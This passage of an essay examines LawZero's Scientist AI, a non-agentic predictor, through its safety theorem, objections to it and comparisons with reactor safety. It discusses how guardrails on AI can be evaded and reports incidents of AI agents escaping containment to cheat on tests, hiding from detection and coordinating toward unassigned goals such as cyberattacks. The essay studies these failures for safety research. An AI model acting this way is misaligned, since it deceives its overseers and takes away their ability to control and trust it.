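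The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a more direct route from tool to agent. Someone might ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treated a large language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in a given situation. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper the researcher would have written a year later. They considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of such models.

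They also warned of potentially fatal problems. If a predictor is asked for a complete solution to AI safety, it might infer that no human could have written one and that the author was therefore a malicious AI, and then output what that AI would write. They called it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictor to predict AI systems.

Their predictor also predicts only what someone could observe. If a thief steals a diamond and hides the theft by putting a screen in front of the security camera, the predictor can correctly predict the camera's picture without revealing that the diamond is gone. Scientist AI is an attempt to predict whether the diamond is still there.

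### The mathematical case of 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, has since tried to prove that such a predictor would be safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two main conditions for training. First, software must label each statement with its source, so that "the bridge is safe" becomes "the builder said the bridge is safe". The predictor then has to estimate whether the bridge really is safe, as one possible explanation of what the builder said. Second, the predictor can forecast consequences, but training must never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

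Training never works perfectly, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. They define this as one whose answers would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail checking them. Their main theorem is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If predictors with random, untrained settings are sorted into groups whose members have about the same error, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

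The proof takes only a few lines once $C$ is assumed to exist, but showing that $R$ and $C$ are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together, and that $C$ is small because training gives no reward for harm. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. A search could refute their claim about $R$ by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim even if it found none.

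The theorem covers only one source of harm:

| Source of harm | Does the theorem cover it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals in the predictor | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Explanations that people can inspect |
| Honest mistakes from too little data or computing | No | Wide margins, or no answer when uncertainty is large |
| Deliberate misuse | No | Guardrails, security and laws |
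| An agent built around the predictor | No | Guardrails and a separate safety case |
| Several predictors interacting | No | Left to future research |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the theorem as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them but leaves those experiments to future work. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier researchers had trained networks to approximate this kind of averaging over theories, but only for short theories in specialized fields and with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

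LawZero has money and computing resources for larger tests. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and was still building its system. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

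### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025. They proposed having another copy of Scientist AI check each answer for harm, and also called for laws and treaties. That check would stop an ordinary user, but not someone who controlled the software and could remove it. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions of the predictor.

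Another objection is that a prediction can change the event it predicts. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing keeps depositors calm, while a forecast of 90 percent starts a run. Both forecasts could then be accurate. A forecast $q$ is consistent with its own effects if

$$q = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{the forecast } q \text{ is published})$$

When several values of $q$ satisfy this, a predictor could in effect choose the future. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the choice, but the forecast may be wrong once people see it. Their 2026 design lets the predictor take publication into account, and separate code then chooses among the consistent forecasts by explicit rules. People can audit these rules, but someone still has to decide which futures the rules should prefer.

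Training might also give AIs goals that nobody intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Bengio and colleagues blame unwanted goals on imitation and on rewards for results, and the training they propose would avoid both.

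Bengio and colleagues also argued in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without, so the system would give it less weight. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024. But this applies only to the theories that the world model writes down, and a goal could also form inside the neural network. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues conceded that they had not completely ruled this out. They expect that such a goal would either show up in the network's explanations or require many coordinated errors, which training would penalize.

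The mathematical condition in the 2026 paper gives limited protection, because it rules out some goals and allows others. In the paper's toy example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor that meets the condition cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it can steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

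The objection about misuse is the hardest to answer by changing how the predictor is trained, because an honest predictor could still give useful advice to a weapons maker or a propagandist. Bengio and colleagues again rely on guardrails, security and law, which are also the main defences against misuse of ordinary AI.

### What carries over from reactors

The Korea Times reports that Bengio wants guardrails for AI similar to nuclear arms controls. The comparison with reactor types below comes from neither him nor his critics.

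The IAEA judges inherent safety one hazard at a time. By that standard, Scientist AI might be inherently safe against hidden goals, if its assumptions hold. Bengio and colleagues went further in 2025 and called the whole system "safe by design", although they also discussed how people could misuse it.

Removing one hazard can make another worse. The AVR's staff went a long time without checking the core's temperature, perhaps partly because they believed the reactor was inherently safe. People who believe an AI has no reason to deceive them may likewise check its answers less carefully, so its honest mistakes would do more damage.

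A non-agentic system could also make other systems more dangerous. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that are good at planning will speed up dangerous agents once those arrive. It considers slowing work on such tools and speeding up work on agents, so that agents arrive before the tools improve too much. That would be reckless, because it would bring the main danger closer to avoid a speculative one. But the post is right to consider what others could do with the tool. Similarly, India's breeder programme supplied plutonium for a nuclear device before the country had a working breeder.

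Scientist AI is close to what Rickover called an academic reactor, so its trivial-looking faults have yet to appear. The software that labels sources could have such a fault, as the sensor sheath did at Monju. The 2026 paper lists what this software must do but gives no finished algorithm. If the software recorded a false claim as a direct measurement, the predictor would treat the claim as a fact.

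Very small calculated risks deserve the same suspicion in both fields. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users before serious harm followed. If 1 percent of predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

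They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But errors can share a cause, as the generator failures at Fukushima did. If there were one chance in 1,000 that a single gap in the data made the predictor misjudge all 10,000 turns, the overall risk would be at least one in 1,000.

That failure would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because harm is measured by what an ideal predictor would believe from the same data, and an ideal predictor would have the same gap. Risk studies of reactors miss some failures in a similar way.

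The whole system's safety also depends on much more than the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposes a software patch, for instance, Scientist AI could forecast the consequences, but other safeguards would have to catch an inaccurate forecast.

One gap between the component and the system appears in the guardrail. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed threshold. (The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and each answer adds 0.01, so every answer passes. If the increases simply add up, then after 1,000 answers a risk of one in a million has become

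$$10^{-6} \times e^{1{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem. They say that anyone who deploys the system must separately show that the whole series of answers is safe, perhaps by giving it a total risk budget.

Designers may also trade a safety gain for something else. HTGR designers used the strength of coated fuel to justify leaving out a leak-tight containment building. LawZero says accuracy and safety do not conflict in its predictor. That may be true of the training, but a company that deploys the guardrail still has to choose a threshold for blocking actions. A strict threshold blocks useful actions along with harmful ones, so customers will push for a looser one. The company might also let an agent handle riskier work because a guardrail is in place.

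### Where the comparison breaks down

The reactor record is a poor argument for staying with agents. The LWR had thousands of reactor-years of operation behind it, so its critics had to show that an alternative could beat a known accident rate. Agents have no comparable record. Companies have used general-purpose agents widely for only a few years, and they replace the underlying models so often that experience with one model may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave.

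The short record is also worrying. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents strengthen the case for developing Scientist AI, which is supposed to prevent such failures. But they do not show that it would work, just as Fukushima did not show that a large SFR would have been safer.

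Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands neural networks. At EBR-II, they could calculate in advance how much warming would stop the chain reaction. Nobody can yet calculate $C$ or $R$ for a predictor this way. That is a reason to trust the safety case for Scientist AI less than a passive reactor's. It doesn't favor agents over Scientist AI, because agents run on neural networks too.

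An agent can also look for weak points in its safeguards and exploit them, which decay heat cannot do. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the best agents. If Branwen is right that systems without agency will be less intelligent, Scientist AI will fall behind those agents when people need it most. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor could in principle learn everything an ordinary language model learns from the same text, but they have not yet shown this in practice.

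Other differences favour Scientist AI. Researchers can train many small predictors, give them chances to influence events, and discard the ones that fail, all at far less cost than building reactors. They can test a predictor on millions of questions in the time it takes to refuel a reactor once. Such tests would quickly expose common faults but could miss rare ones or those that appear only in larger models.

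Scientist AI could also be useful without replacing agents. A company could add it to an existing agent as a guardrail, much as Westinghouse added passive cooling to a water-cooled reactor in the AP1000. Agents' head start in the market would then matter less than the LWR's did. But the combined system would still pursue goals, so its safety would depend on how often the guardrail detected harmful actions and whether the agent could get around it.
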